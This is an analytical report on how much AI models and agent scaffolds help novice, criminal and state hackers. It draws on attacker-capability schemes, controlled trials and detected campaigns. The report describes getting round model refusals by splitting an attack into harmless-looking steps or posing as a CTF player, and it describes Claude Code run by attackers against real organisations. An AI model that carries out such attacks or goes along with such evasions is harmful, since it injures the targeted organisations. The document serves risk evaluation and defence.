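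The levels classify operations, not groups. A capable gang that spends months on one bank is running an OC3 operation, but its untargeted or low-priority attacks belong in OC2. An evaluator who assumes many attempts a year should therefore not assume that the gang spends its full budget on each one. Similarly, the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations get OC5 resources.

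The budgets also exclude what the attacker already has. RAND notes that a newly developed attack on a web browser might cost $500,000, while a state that maintains a collection of such attacks pays far less for each use. Similarly, a scaffold that an agency built last year adds almost nothing to the cost of its next operation. An evaluator who limits scaffold development to the budget of a single operation could therefore underestimate what a state team can do.

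RAND designed the levels for defenders, so some of them don't suit AI tests well. OC3 includes both a criminal syndicate and a disgruntled employee because protecting against either takes a similar investment. None of the definitions mentions skill with AI, so OC3 could cover both a syndicate that can build a good hacking agent and an employee who has a valid password but doesn't know how to build an agent.

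### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes rating attackers separately on six attributes, one of which is skill with AI. Each attribute has four or five tiers, and a profile lists one code for each attribute. Zhang's worked example from cybercrime is a group of five people who want money, with the profile [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2].

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | The criminal group |
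|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces; runs its own model; builds workflows around models; modifies weights; makes breakthroughs | S3: builds workflows |
| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None; knows the concepts; has some expertise and can plan; works independently; has mastery | P2: knows the concepts |
| Organisational capacity (C) | Individual or small cluster; informal group; specialised roles; central command; institution | C2: informal group |
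| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available; restricted access; self-controlled; large-scale | I3: self-controlled |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000; to $50,000; to $1 million; to $10 million; above that | F3: $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day; to a week; to a month; to six months; longer | T2: a day to a week |

The group in this profile has money and can build software around a model, but it knows little about its targets and doesn't want to wait long for a payoff. Zhang concludes that AI would probably help it most by filling gaps in its knowledge. Zhang's other example, a radicalised microbiology researcher working alone, already has the knowledge and several months to spend, but little money, and would benefit more from help with planning. Labelling both of them "moderately capable" in a policy would hide this difference.

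The criminal group also doesn't fit any single RAND level. A team of five falls between OC2 and OC3, a budget approaching $1 million is typical of OC3, and a week is less time than even OC2 allows. An evaluator using a single scale would have to ignore at least one of these facts.

Technical sophistication is the attribute most relevant to scaffolds. At S3, an attacker can connect a model to other tools and run long tasks automatically, which amounts to building a scaffold. S1 covers anyone who directs a model through an existing interface, so it does not seem to distinguish a person typing into a chat window from one giving simple instructions to an off-the-shelf agent. In the invented test of 100 tasks, that difference changed a novice's uplift from 8 to 33. An evaluator who uses Zhang's scheme for novices should therefore also specify whether the novice can install and run an agent.

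The order of the tiers may not fit every attacker either. A programmer could build elaborate workflows on a commercial model without running their own model, and so reach S3 without passing through S2. Zhang accepts that the tiers are only roughly cumulative.

Zhang based the money and time tiers on past cases. The lower money tiers rely heavily on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Some criminal organisations have far more money. The ransomware group Conti reportedly spent $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services, and Zhang places it in the $1 million to $10 million tier.

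For cyberattacks, the time tiers use reports from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. Zhang defines the time horizon to include preparation but acknowledges that these figures start at the break-in. They therefore leave out any time spent building or adapting a scaffold. A group that leaves a network within a week of breaking in may have prepared for months, so T2 could easily be too short for it.

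### The attackers in developers' policies

Few developers describe their attackers in this much detail. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026. The most specific description was in the AI company Magic's July 2024 policy, which considers a malicious attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, "spending 3 months and $1m in compute", who might break critical infrastructure. That description gives a skill level, a period and a budget, so an evaluator could start to design a matched test from it.

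Other policies give only the attacker's level of skill. Amazon's February 2025 policy refers to a "moderately skilled actor", which it says could mean someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive security. Microsoft's policy, from the same month, distinguishes low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert attackers, but Zhang found no explanation in such policies of where low skill ends and medium skill begins. OpenAI's April 2025 policy mentions "professional hackers" without describing their resources. Five of the twelve policies, those of Anthropic, Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI, describe no attacker when they discuss hacking.

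Zhang notes that the developers most prominent in the survey make closed-weight models. Most major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published nothing comparable. These developers have more reason to describe their attackers carefully, because anyone can download and modify their models, and they can't withdraw a model or monitor its use afterward.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reviews the policies of the forum's members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each policy sets thresholds, which are levels of capability or harm at which the developer must take further precautions. Most thresholds concern either help for people with little security expertise or attacks that an AI can carry out from start to finish by itself. The thresholds generally don't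 address how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model, although the forum recognises that these groups may be able to do the most harm.

The forum suggests that skilled groups may get less immediate value from AI and may pay more attention to international norms. The first claim is plausible for some of these groups, but an evaluator can test it by measuring their uplift. The second seems doubtful for criminal gangs. In the invented case with low novice uplift, a policy that considered only novices would cover $5 million of added harm and miss $50 million.

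Thresholds for fully automated attacks fill part of this gap, because a model that can attack a company without human help is dangerous whoever uses it. They could still miss a model that can't complete an attack alone but makes a team of experts much faster. Microsoft's policy is a partial exception, because its most serious level includes a model that helps "a well-resourced and expert actor" develop new strategies against well-defended targets.

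These policies change quickly. The forum's list of thresholds dates from January 2026, and by 8 April both Anthropic and Meta had published newer versions. The quotations here come from the versions in force at the time of Zhang's April survey, and some developers may have changed their wording since.

The European Commission's code for AI developers is more precise about who might steal model weights. It describes an outside attacker with about ten experienced professionals, several months and a budget of up to €1 million, which is almost the same as RAND's OC3. Developers must also match the elicitation that misusers could do, but the code doesn't specify those misusers' resources, so developers have to work them out. A developer could use the weight-theft description as a starting point for a criminal team, as long as it also considered the team's skill with AI.

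### Whether the tiers are too precise

One objection to all these schemes is that they make guesses look like measurements. "Ten people and $1 million", for example, is an expert judgement about a kind of operation that its organisers keep secret. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum and says that they reduce several factors to a single scale. The experts it consulted also agreed much less about what attackers at OC4 and OC5 could do than about the lower levels, so the figures are least reliable for the attackers who could do the most damage.

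Codes are easy to get wrong, and those for Zhang's criminal group don't match its written description. The description gives the group "intermediate" fluency with AI, which is the name of tier S2, but the group is coded S3. It also says that the group rents its infrastructure, but the group is coded I3, which is for infrastructure that the attacker owns and operates. Rented servers would fit I2, or even I1, which includes commercially available computing. The mismatch in AI fluency is serious when choosing a scaffold, because an S3 group can build one around a model and an S2 group may not be able to.

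Readers can spot these mistakes only because Zhang gives both a description and a set of codes with published definitions, so the mistakes are not a reason to prefer vague labels. If the profile had just said "a moderately capable gang", nobody could have noticed the inconsistency, and each reader would have imagined a different gang.

Zhang makes a similar argument from company ratings. Six major agencies rate companies on their environmental, social and governance records, but their ratings often differ, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.71. A study of the ratings traced 38% of the disagreement to the agencies' different choices of what to assess. AI developers who assume different attackers could disagree about risk in the same way without realising it. A shared list of attributes would show where their choices differ, though it wouldn't make them choose the same attacker.

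The best way to avoid false precision is probably to use ranges and check whether the uncertainty affects the result. Zhang's scheme allows ranges, so an evaluator unsure about the criminal group could write S2–S3. The uncertainty makes little difference if the group can download a suitable scaffold and run it. If the group would have to build the scaffold itself, the evaluator needs better evidence about its skills or should report results for both S2 and S3.

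Precise tiers can also go out of date without anyone changing them. A $1,000 budget stays in OC1 year after year, but the help it buys from a language model depends on current models and prices. Scaffolds change too, so an amateur who can download a good free agent today may be better equipped than a funded team was a few years ago, though each would still have the same code. RAND's levels and Zhang's attributes describe what attackers bring with them, so the evaluator also has to find out what others had published or put on sale by the date of the test.

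## Checking what novices can obtain

Few novices could build a good hacking scaffold, but this limits them only if they also can't install one. RAND, which defined the five levels of operational capacity, has tried the same hacking challenges first with people using chatbots and then with Claude Code, an off-the-shelf agent.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

AISI commissioned Aguirre and colleagues at RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Their randomised controlled trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers separated novices from technical participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

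Participants had up to eight hours to work through three attack chains, each a series of questions covering a complete attack. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most uplift estimates were not statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced differences of that size.

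A trial of this size can't measure an 18-point gap precisely once the participants are split by skill. Suppose there were 28 novices in each group, and 8 finished with AI and 3 without. The gap would be 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 38, which is compatible with either no uplift or a very large one.

The null result on the harder chains is of a different kind, because if nobody finishes with or without AI, the uplift in completions is zero no matter how much further the AI users got. The trial is therefore good evidence that 2025 chatbots could not get novices through a difficult attack, but weak evidence that they didn't help novices get partway.

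Novices' uplift was largest on the first questions of each chain, which the researchers call "onboarding" uplift. They suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, without making them much better at every later step. Novices who completed a challenge were also 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, although these differences were not significant either. The comparison may understate the time saved, since the novices who finished with AI probably included some slower people who would not have finished without it.

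### Help with one step at a time

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, also tested 2025 models with novices, but gave the novices more help. A script kiddie is a low-skilled, opportunistic attacker who traditionally runs other people's programs. The researchers designed eight tasks that such a person might realistically try, covering five of the attack stages in MITRE ATT&CK. They divided each task into steps that look harmless on their own, and experts checked that the steps were feasible.

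Ten models from four families rarely refused to help with these steps, even though they identified the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most of them wrote functionally complete code. The code from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini was the closest to ready for use.

In the study's 101 human attempts, novices with the AI-written code got almost one step further on average than those with the internet alone, and they completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, estimated that a randomly chosen participant with the code would outperform a randomly chosen one without it 59% of the time (95% confidence interval 46% to 72%). The interval includes 50%, which would mean no difference, so the result is not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to having only eight tasks.

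The weaker participants gained most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. If the researchers ranked people by their unaided results, some of this gain would have appeared even without the code, because people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time.

It is hard to say that novices in general would get this uplift, because experts did the planning. Dividing an attack into workable steps is a large part of the skill, and here it also hid the code's purpose from the models. A novice with a chat window would have to divide the attack and hide its purpose without an expert. The study therefore shows what a novice could do with a model and a good plan, which might come from a published guide or, increasingly, from an agent that does its own planning.

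Both studies found modest gains that mostly stopped short of a finished attack. Completing one more step helps an attacker only if they can also complete the remaining steps.

### The same challenges with Claude Code

Sperisen and colleagues, a RAND team that shares members with the trial's, then gave the challenges to Claude Code running two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour. Model usage cost less than $20 for all the challenges combined, or less than 2% of the $1,000 maximum budget for OC1, RAND's lowest attacker level.

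The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge and the agent needed help only with stalled processes, so the researchers concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out these attacks.

Novices without AI completed almost none of the harder challenges, so nearly everything they achieve with the agent counts as uplift. If six in ten novices could install Claude Code and run it as successfully as RAND's researchers did, a rough estimate of their uplift on those challenges would be about 60 percentage points. If all of them could, it would be close to 100.

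No novices took part in this test, so the real proportion is unknown. The researchers knew that the challenges had solutions, and they could probably tell a stalled process from a slow one more easily than a beginner could. The plain prompts show that the agent didn't need to be told how to attack, but not that a beginner would have left it alone when it was doing well and stepped in when it wasn't.

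In at least one run, a model found and used the progress that a different model had already made on the same target. RAND presents this as a warning that agents could exploit systems whose owners had not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. Using that progress also saved the model time and money, so its reported time and cost are probably too low. Even if the true cost were several times higher, a novice could still afford it.

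### Separating the model from the scaffold

The scaffold, the models and the people in charge all changed between RAND's two tests.

| | Models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window, used by recruited participants | Almost nobody finished the harder challenges | Not tested |
| Claude Code, run by RAND's researchers | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

To separate the causes, RAND would have needed to test the two missing combinations of model and scaffold. Success by novices using Opus 4.6 in a chat window would have shown that the newer model was enough, and success with Opus 4.1 in Claude Code would have shown the same for the scaffold. Perhaps neither change would have worked without the other.

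*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating them. The researchers held a 24-hour university campus competition with 17 new challenges, so that no model could have learned the solutions in training. Human participants could use a chat assistant that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5. The researchers also ran the same three models without human help in four scaffolds: Claude Code, a proprietary security agent, and two academic agents designed for CTFs. Each agent had up to three attempts at each challenge.

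| Scaffold | Solved with Sonnet 4.5 | With Opus 4.1 | With Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 of 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent (academic) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent (academic) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 solved 11 challenges. Sonnet 4.5 with Cybench's scaffold solved only 3, as did Claude Code with Haiku 3.5. An agent needed both a strong model and a good scaffold to do well on these challenges.

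Participants in RAND's trial had used Opus 4.1 as a chatbot. In Claude Code, the same model solved 8 of the 17 challenges by itself. This suggests that some of the difficulty people had in the trial came from the chat window rather than the model. RAND's challenges were different, so the result doesn't show how many of them Opus 4.1 would have solved in Claude Code.

The competition's chat logs help to explain why. Participants usually ran the assistant's suggested commands and pasted back the results, with a median delay of 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. The challenge designer, who reviewed some of the logs, thought that these users were acting mainly as an interface between the AI and the computer. A scaffold does the same job faster and without fatigue. Participants who knew more about security contributed more, such as a theory about the flaw or a detail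 that wasn't available to the model.

The best agent, the proprietary one with Sonnet 4.5, would have come second among the human teams, and Claude Code with the same model would have come third. These rankings don't cleanly compare agents with chat users, because fewer than half of the 95 competitors took part in the study and the leading teams were not made up of novices. The comparison between scaffolds is more reliable. Claude Code, a general-purpose product that anyone can subscribe to, easily beat two scaffolds that researchers had designed for hacking exercises. Tang and colleagues think it won because it was more flexible. It could install tools when it needed them and type commands directly, while the academic agents had fixed or unfamiliar tools. One of the academic agents could not keep a web session open, so it failed the web challenges whichever model it used.

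Evaluators therefore can't assume that their own scaffold is better than one a novice can get, even if experts built it. If it is weaker, their test will underestimate what a novice can do.

The newer models must have mattered in RAND's test as well. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling in length every 4.7 months, as measured by how long human experts take. At that rate, the tasks become about 2.4 times as long in half a year. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate estimate by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, that Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours.

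Older models may also have held novices back by giving them bad advice. This appears to have happened in a 2025 biology laboratory trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed its transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given participants incorrect instructions, so the novices' lack of hands-on experience was not the only obstacle. If RAND's chatbots also gave bad advice, a better model would have helped even in a chat window.

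The split between model and scaffold matters little for estimating what a novice can do today, because a Claude Code subscriber gets both. It matters more for forecasting, because if the scaffold accounts for most of the gain, the danger grows when someone adds a good scaffold to a model that is already public. An evaluator who tested that model only in a chat window would miss the change.

### Building a scaffold and installing one

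RAND's participants were no more able to write an agent in April 2026 than in January, but what they could obtain had changed, or at least RAND had shown what was available. Novices' inability to build scaffolds is therefore mostly irrelevant to challenges like these, because others have already built them.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a case study of one beginner using such a scaffold. The beginner was one of the researchers, a computer science student with about six years' experience running computer systems but none in hacking. She used Cybersecurity AI (CAI), a free framework that connects language models to standard security tools, mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. She attempted five challenges from Austria's national competition, and the researchers compared her results with those of 29 people who had tried them the year before.

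She solved four of the five, including the one rated hardest, which took her 4 hours compared with an average of 7.7 reported by the people who had solved it the year before. But a beginners' challenge took her 7 hours, against an average of 1.8, because the framework couldn't use a debugger properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. She gave up on the fifth challenge after 10 hours and 20 attempts.

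This is only one person's experience, and her earlier career probably helped a lot. She had also practised with CAI on another set of challenges, and her co-author already knew the tool. The case shows that someone with general computing skills could use a free hacking agent productively, even with models that are now very old, but she had to repair its failures herself. Claude Code with newer models needed much less repair in RAND's test.

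More scaffolds become available as researchers publish them. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) defends making an offensive agent public partly by arguing that this adds minimal risk, since others have already released such tools and people can easily create them. Researchers who want to publish an agent have a reason to believe this, and "easily" presumably means easily for a programmer. But the point about earlier releases applies to novices too, because once several capable agents are free to download, withholding one more does little to keep novices from having a scaffold.

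Novices' inability to build their own agent still protects against attacks that no ready-made agent is good enough to carry out. Those attacks might require an agent to coordinate many stages against a defended network, or to use tools that nobody sells. Anthropic regards the scaffolding that attackers build around a model as a durable way to distinguish the more dangerous groups. But for novices, this protection lasts only until a general-purpose agent can do the same work, and the models inside those agents keep improving. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built.

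### What still stands in a novice's way

RAND names installation as the barrier, because some people without a technical background may find it daunting to install and run Claude Code. It expects this to matter less over time, partly because a chatbot can explain the steps. Neither RAND study measured how many novices would manage to install and run it.

Whether novices can install such a program depends heavily on who counts as a novice. AISI describes the "technical non-expert" in its own tests as someone with some technical expertise but limited knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Such a person has probably installed many similar programs. Someone who has never typed a command might need an afternoon of help, or might give up. If an evaluator groups the two together, the average will describe neither. Even so, installation is a much smaller obstacle than years of security training,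 because a person has to do it only once and can get past it with help from a friend or a video.

Choosing a target is harder to judge, because an exercise supplies a target with a known weakness. A real attacker has to find an organisation that has something worth taking and a weakness the agent can exploit. If the attacker has a particular victim in mind, such as a former employer, that victim may have no such weakness.

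An attacker who will accept any victim has an easier task. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent can break into one system in a hundred, and each attempt takes an hour and costs $5. The attacker would then succeed about once for every $500 and 100 hours, which is within OC1's limits of several days and $1,000. A low success rate therefore protects a particular company much better than it protects companies in general. RAND considers it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. That claim goes beyond RAND's experiment, which used systems with no one defending them.

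A novice may also fail to notice when the agent is going wrong. In the campus competition, the proprietary agent was given a program that needed a graphical display, which its environment didn't have. It used its entire budget trying to start the program. The agent's developers later repeated the challenge with an experienced person watching. That person told the agent to study the code instead of running it and supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and the agent then solved the challenge. With occasional guidance of this kind, the agent solved two of the five challenges it had failed on its own.

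Beginners were poor at giving such guidance. Those who knew little about security often followed the assistant down a dead end, and some just kept asking it to solve the whole challenge again. That worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' attempts overall. Experience with AI seems to have partly made up for not knowing much about security. Among participants who knew little about hacking, 91% of those who had used AI on many security challenges solved more than one challenge, while 85% of those without AI experience solved one or none. The groups were small, and participants rated their own experience. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, also warns that entry-level users can lack the knowledge to check an AI's output and the skill to direct it, though it sells training and so has an interest in that conclusion.

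How much this matters depends on how often a person has to step in to help the agent. RAND's researchers only had to deal with stalled processes, and the whole set cost less than $20, so a novice could simply start again. Bad judgement is a bigger problem in a real attack, where repeated failures can alert the victim and mistakes can identify the attacker. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with ready-made agents but left serious gaps in the work.

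The remaining barrier is the safeguards that AI companies put on their models. In RAND's chatbot trial, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. Of those, 40% had to follow up three or more times, so refusals seriously slowed about one AI user in five. Refusals seem to affect beginners most. In the campus competition, 91% of refusals occurred in the logs of people with little experience with AI. Some of these people made requests that sounded plainly criminal, such as asking for a named target's social security number. The autonomous agents, which wrote their own prompts, did not have the same trouble.

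*Script Kiddie Uplift* suggests that a person can avoid most refusals by asking for one harmless-looking step at a time. This takes some planning, and a novice who hands the whole job to an agent loses the advantage because doing so reveals the attack's purpose. Safeguards may therefore work better against novices who delegate everything than against those who understand enough to divide the work. They could also work less well in a real attack than the refusal rates imply if the attacker pretends to be a player in a CTF.

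Safeguards run by a company also don't apply to a model that someone else can download and modify. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) predicts that people will pass such models around without guardrails, as they once passed around hacking tools. The essay goes too far in calling smaller open models as good as the leading commercial ones, but open models lag by only a short time. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges. A novice who can find somewhere to run GLM-5.2 and connect it to a free agent may now be able to solve them too, without depending on a company that could refuse.

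## Checking what criminal and state teams can build

An evaluator who uses a skilled team as the reference attacker usually assumes that the team could build a scaffold about as good as the evaluator's own. Researchers can't test this assumption by recruiting ransomware gangs or spies for a trial, the way RAND recruited novices, so the evidence has to come from attacks that someone detected and investigated.

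### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

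The group used Claude Code as its agent and connected it to open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own software consisted of connectors that let the model operate these tools and a coordinating program that split each attack into small tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude, tracked progress and moved the attack from one stage to the next. Anthropic describes this custom work as "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities".

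Evaluators build the same kinds of parts, so the campaign is strong evidence that at least one state group could make the type of scaffold evaluators use. It is weaker evidence of how good the group's scaffold was, because a handful of successes among 30 real organisations can't be converted into a score on a CTF or cyber range. The scaffold may have been better or worse than a typical evaluator's.

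Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it, and the final choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic based this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of activity, so it could miss work that people did without Claude. The estimate also leaves out the work of building the framework.

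The operators had to check the agent's results because Claude sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. In a CTF, the scoring software does some of this checking by rejecting false flags. An attacker can quickly test a password too, but may need an expert to judge whether a stolen document is valuable. A test that rejects every wrong answer may therefore give the agent a little hidden help, even if its scaffold matches the attacker's exactly.

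### Whether skill still matters

Anthropic later looked for what distinguishes its most dangerous users. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

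Having an agent did not distinguish the riskiest accounts. About 80% of the people had used Claude Code, and those who used only the chat window, only a coding agent or only direct programming access had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. This is a little surprising, because the scoring method adds points for coding agents and programming access. Technical skill also accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28).

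GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 MITRE ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to the group's scaffold, which let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. They expect scaffolding to make attacks far more autonomous, and to become the main difference between attackers as more of them use AI for the same techniques. This forecast is plausible but relies heavily on one campaign.

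Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, studied logs and files that attackers' AI tools had left behind. It concluded instead that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Less skilled people could produce working malware but had trouble improving it.

One French-speaking operator, whom Talos rates as a novice-to-intermediate programmer, used AI to turn published research into a system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The files contained results from 54 of the 9,180 entries on the target list, or about 0.6%. Some of the system's features didn't work as advertised. A Spanish-speaking operator started from OpenClaw, a ready-made agent framework, and wrote instructions that gave the agent a role, a memory and a method. After guiding the agent's first attempts, the operator left it to work through a list of targets.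 In at least one case the agent copied an application's database, with records of more than 1,300 users.

The most advanced example was Hephaestus, a custom framework with more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written playbooks. Its operators ran several campaigns over months. The framework could go from studying a victim to establishing lasting access without human intervention. Talos found a series of successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia.

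The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Anthropic's scores reflect how concerning someone's use of AI was, and Guru and colleagues caution that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. A poor programmer can get a high score by asking for dangerous things. Talos looked at the software people produced, which is closer to what an evaluator needs to know. However, it judged skill partly from the same logs and code that it used to judge the results, which would make skill and results look connected even if the connection were weak. It also described only a few cases.

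Still, the variation among those cases is a good reason not to assume that every criminal group has the equivalent of Hephaestus. One Turkish-speaking operator mined cryptocurrency on as many as 582 hijacked machines at once. The operator also wanted several AI workers to divide the work and take orders through a messaging app, but Talos found no evidence that this system ever ran.

### Custom frameworks and ready-made ones

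A team that can build a scaffold may still prefer to download one. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series on attackers' use of AI, describes a suspected China-linked group that used two ready-made hacking agents, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The group paired one of them with an existing memory system to give the agent a lasting record of its targets.

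Google also observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether code for exploiting them worked. That requires some automation, but much less than a full hacking agent. Other attackers experimented with a Claude Code add-on containing more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases. If a test models an attacker who could download that add-on, a similar library in the evaluator's scaffold would not add help that the attacker lacks.

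Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table compares some of these with the 2025 campaign and with cases from Talos and Google.

| Attackers | Built themselves | Took ready-made | Left to people | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Coordinating program and connectors | Claude Code, security tools | Choosing targets, approving main steps | Anthropic |
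| Russian espionage operation | Hacking tools and AI workflows to run them | Claude Code | Choosing targets, adjusting the workflows | Anthropic |
| Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates | Systems for finding flaws, studying targets and collecting documents | Claude, existing analysis programs | Development, some hands-on work in break-ins | Anthropic |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Workflow dividing the job among agents | Open-source hacking platform | Setting the scope for each target | Anthropic |
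| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Scanner, search engine for stolen data | Public agent framework | Directing the agents | Anthropic |
| Operators of Hephaestus | Agents and playbooks | Paid data services | Nothing during an attack | Cisco Talos |
| Suspected China-linked group | No custom part reported | Two hacking agents, memory system | Probably light supervision | Google |

Most of these attackers combined custom parts with ready-made ones. Small groups also built more than their size would suggest. The group with two undergraduates ran teams of agents that shared records between sessions, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network devices in one month. The students had some background in security, as one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The hacktivist worked alone, so by headcount ranks at most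 OC2 on RAND's scale, but got inside at least 14 of 42 tracked targets.

Ready-made agents also helped a criminal reach the scale of the 2025 state campaign. The Russian-speaking criminal in the table attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, using one method with small changes. The criminal was trying to access an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to do so failed.

These cases complicate the forecast by Guru and colleagues that scaffolding will separate the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Three months after that forecast, Anthropic reported that anyone can download public frameworks, such as PentAGI, that reproduce much of the scaffolding behind the 2025 campaign. If so, having a scaffold of that kind no longer sets a group apart, although having a much better one still could.

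Anthropic goes further and argues that criminal and state attackers now differ mainly in intent, not sophistication. That seems too strong. Its cases show that small groups can attack many organisations at once, often by familiar methods, but not that those groups could get into a well-defended target that a state agency is willing to spend a year on.

Ready-made frameworks spread further in the autumn. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised defenders on intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar frameworks. These frameworks were designed for penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such frameworks can link the stages of an attack automatically, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. According to LeMagIT's *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend* (2026), the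 wave of attacks began in Asia in September and was still spreading at the start of December.

ARTEX also shows how hard it is to take a scaffold away from attackers. Its author withdrew it on 8 October, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition were still in use in late November. One copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in. A skilled team could inspect the code before running it, but a novice would probably have to trust it.

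The amount of human work seems to have fallen too. In February, Google reported that AI had made attackers more productive at studying targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. By November, Google saw them increasingly using frameworks in which several agents work autonomously. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google calls exploit_agent. If the attack was fully automated, it went further than the 2025 campaign, in which people still approved the main steps.

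### What detected attacks can and can't establish

A detected framework shows that someone had it by a certain date, so it sets a lower bound on what the most capable attackers can build. Investigators have found tools, memory and several coordinated agents in use, so evaluators can reasonably assume that some state and criminal teams have them. The most capable attackers may be able to build much more. For example, none of the cases involved an automated search as large as AgentFlow's, but a well-funded agency could pay for one and keep the result secret.

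The lower bound applies to the best teams, not typical ones. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them for being notable and novel. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify. Talos depended on attackers who left their logs where researchers could find them, so more careful attackers would be missing.

Estimating how common custom scaffolds are from detected teams alone can badly distort the result. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 out of 1,000 criminal teams have built one. Their agents are noisy, so investigators catch 40% of these teams but only 4% of the others. They catch 20 teams with custom scaffolds and 38 without, so about a third of the detected teams have one, compared with 5% of all teams. If custom scaffolds made teams harder to catch, the estimate would be too low instead.

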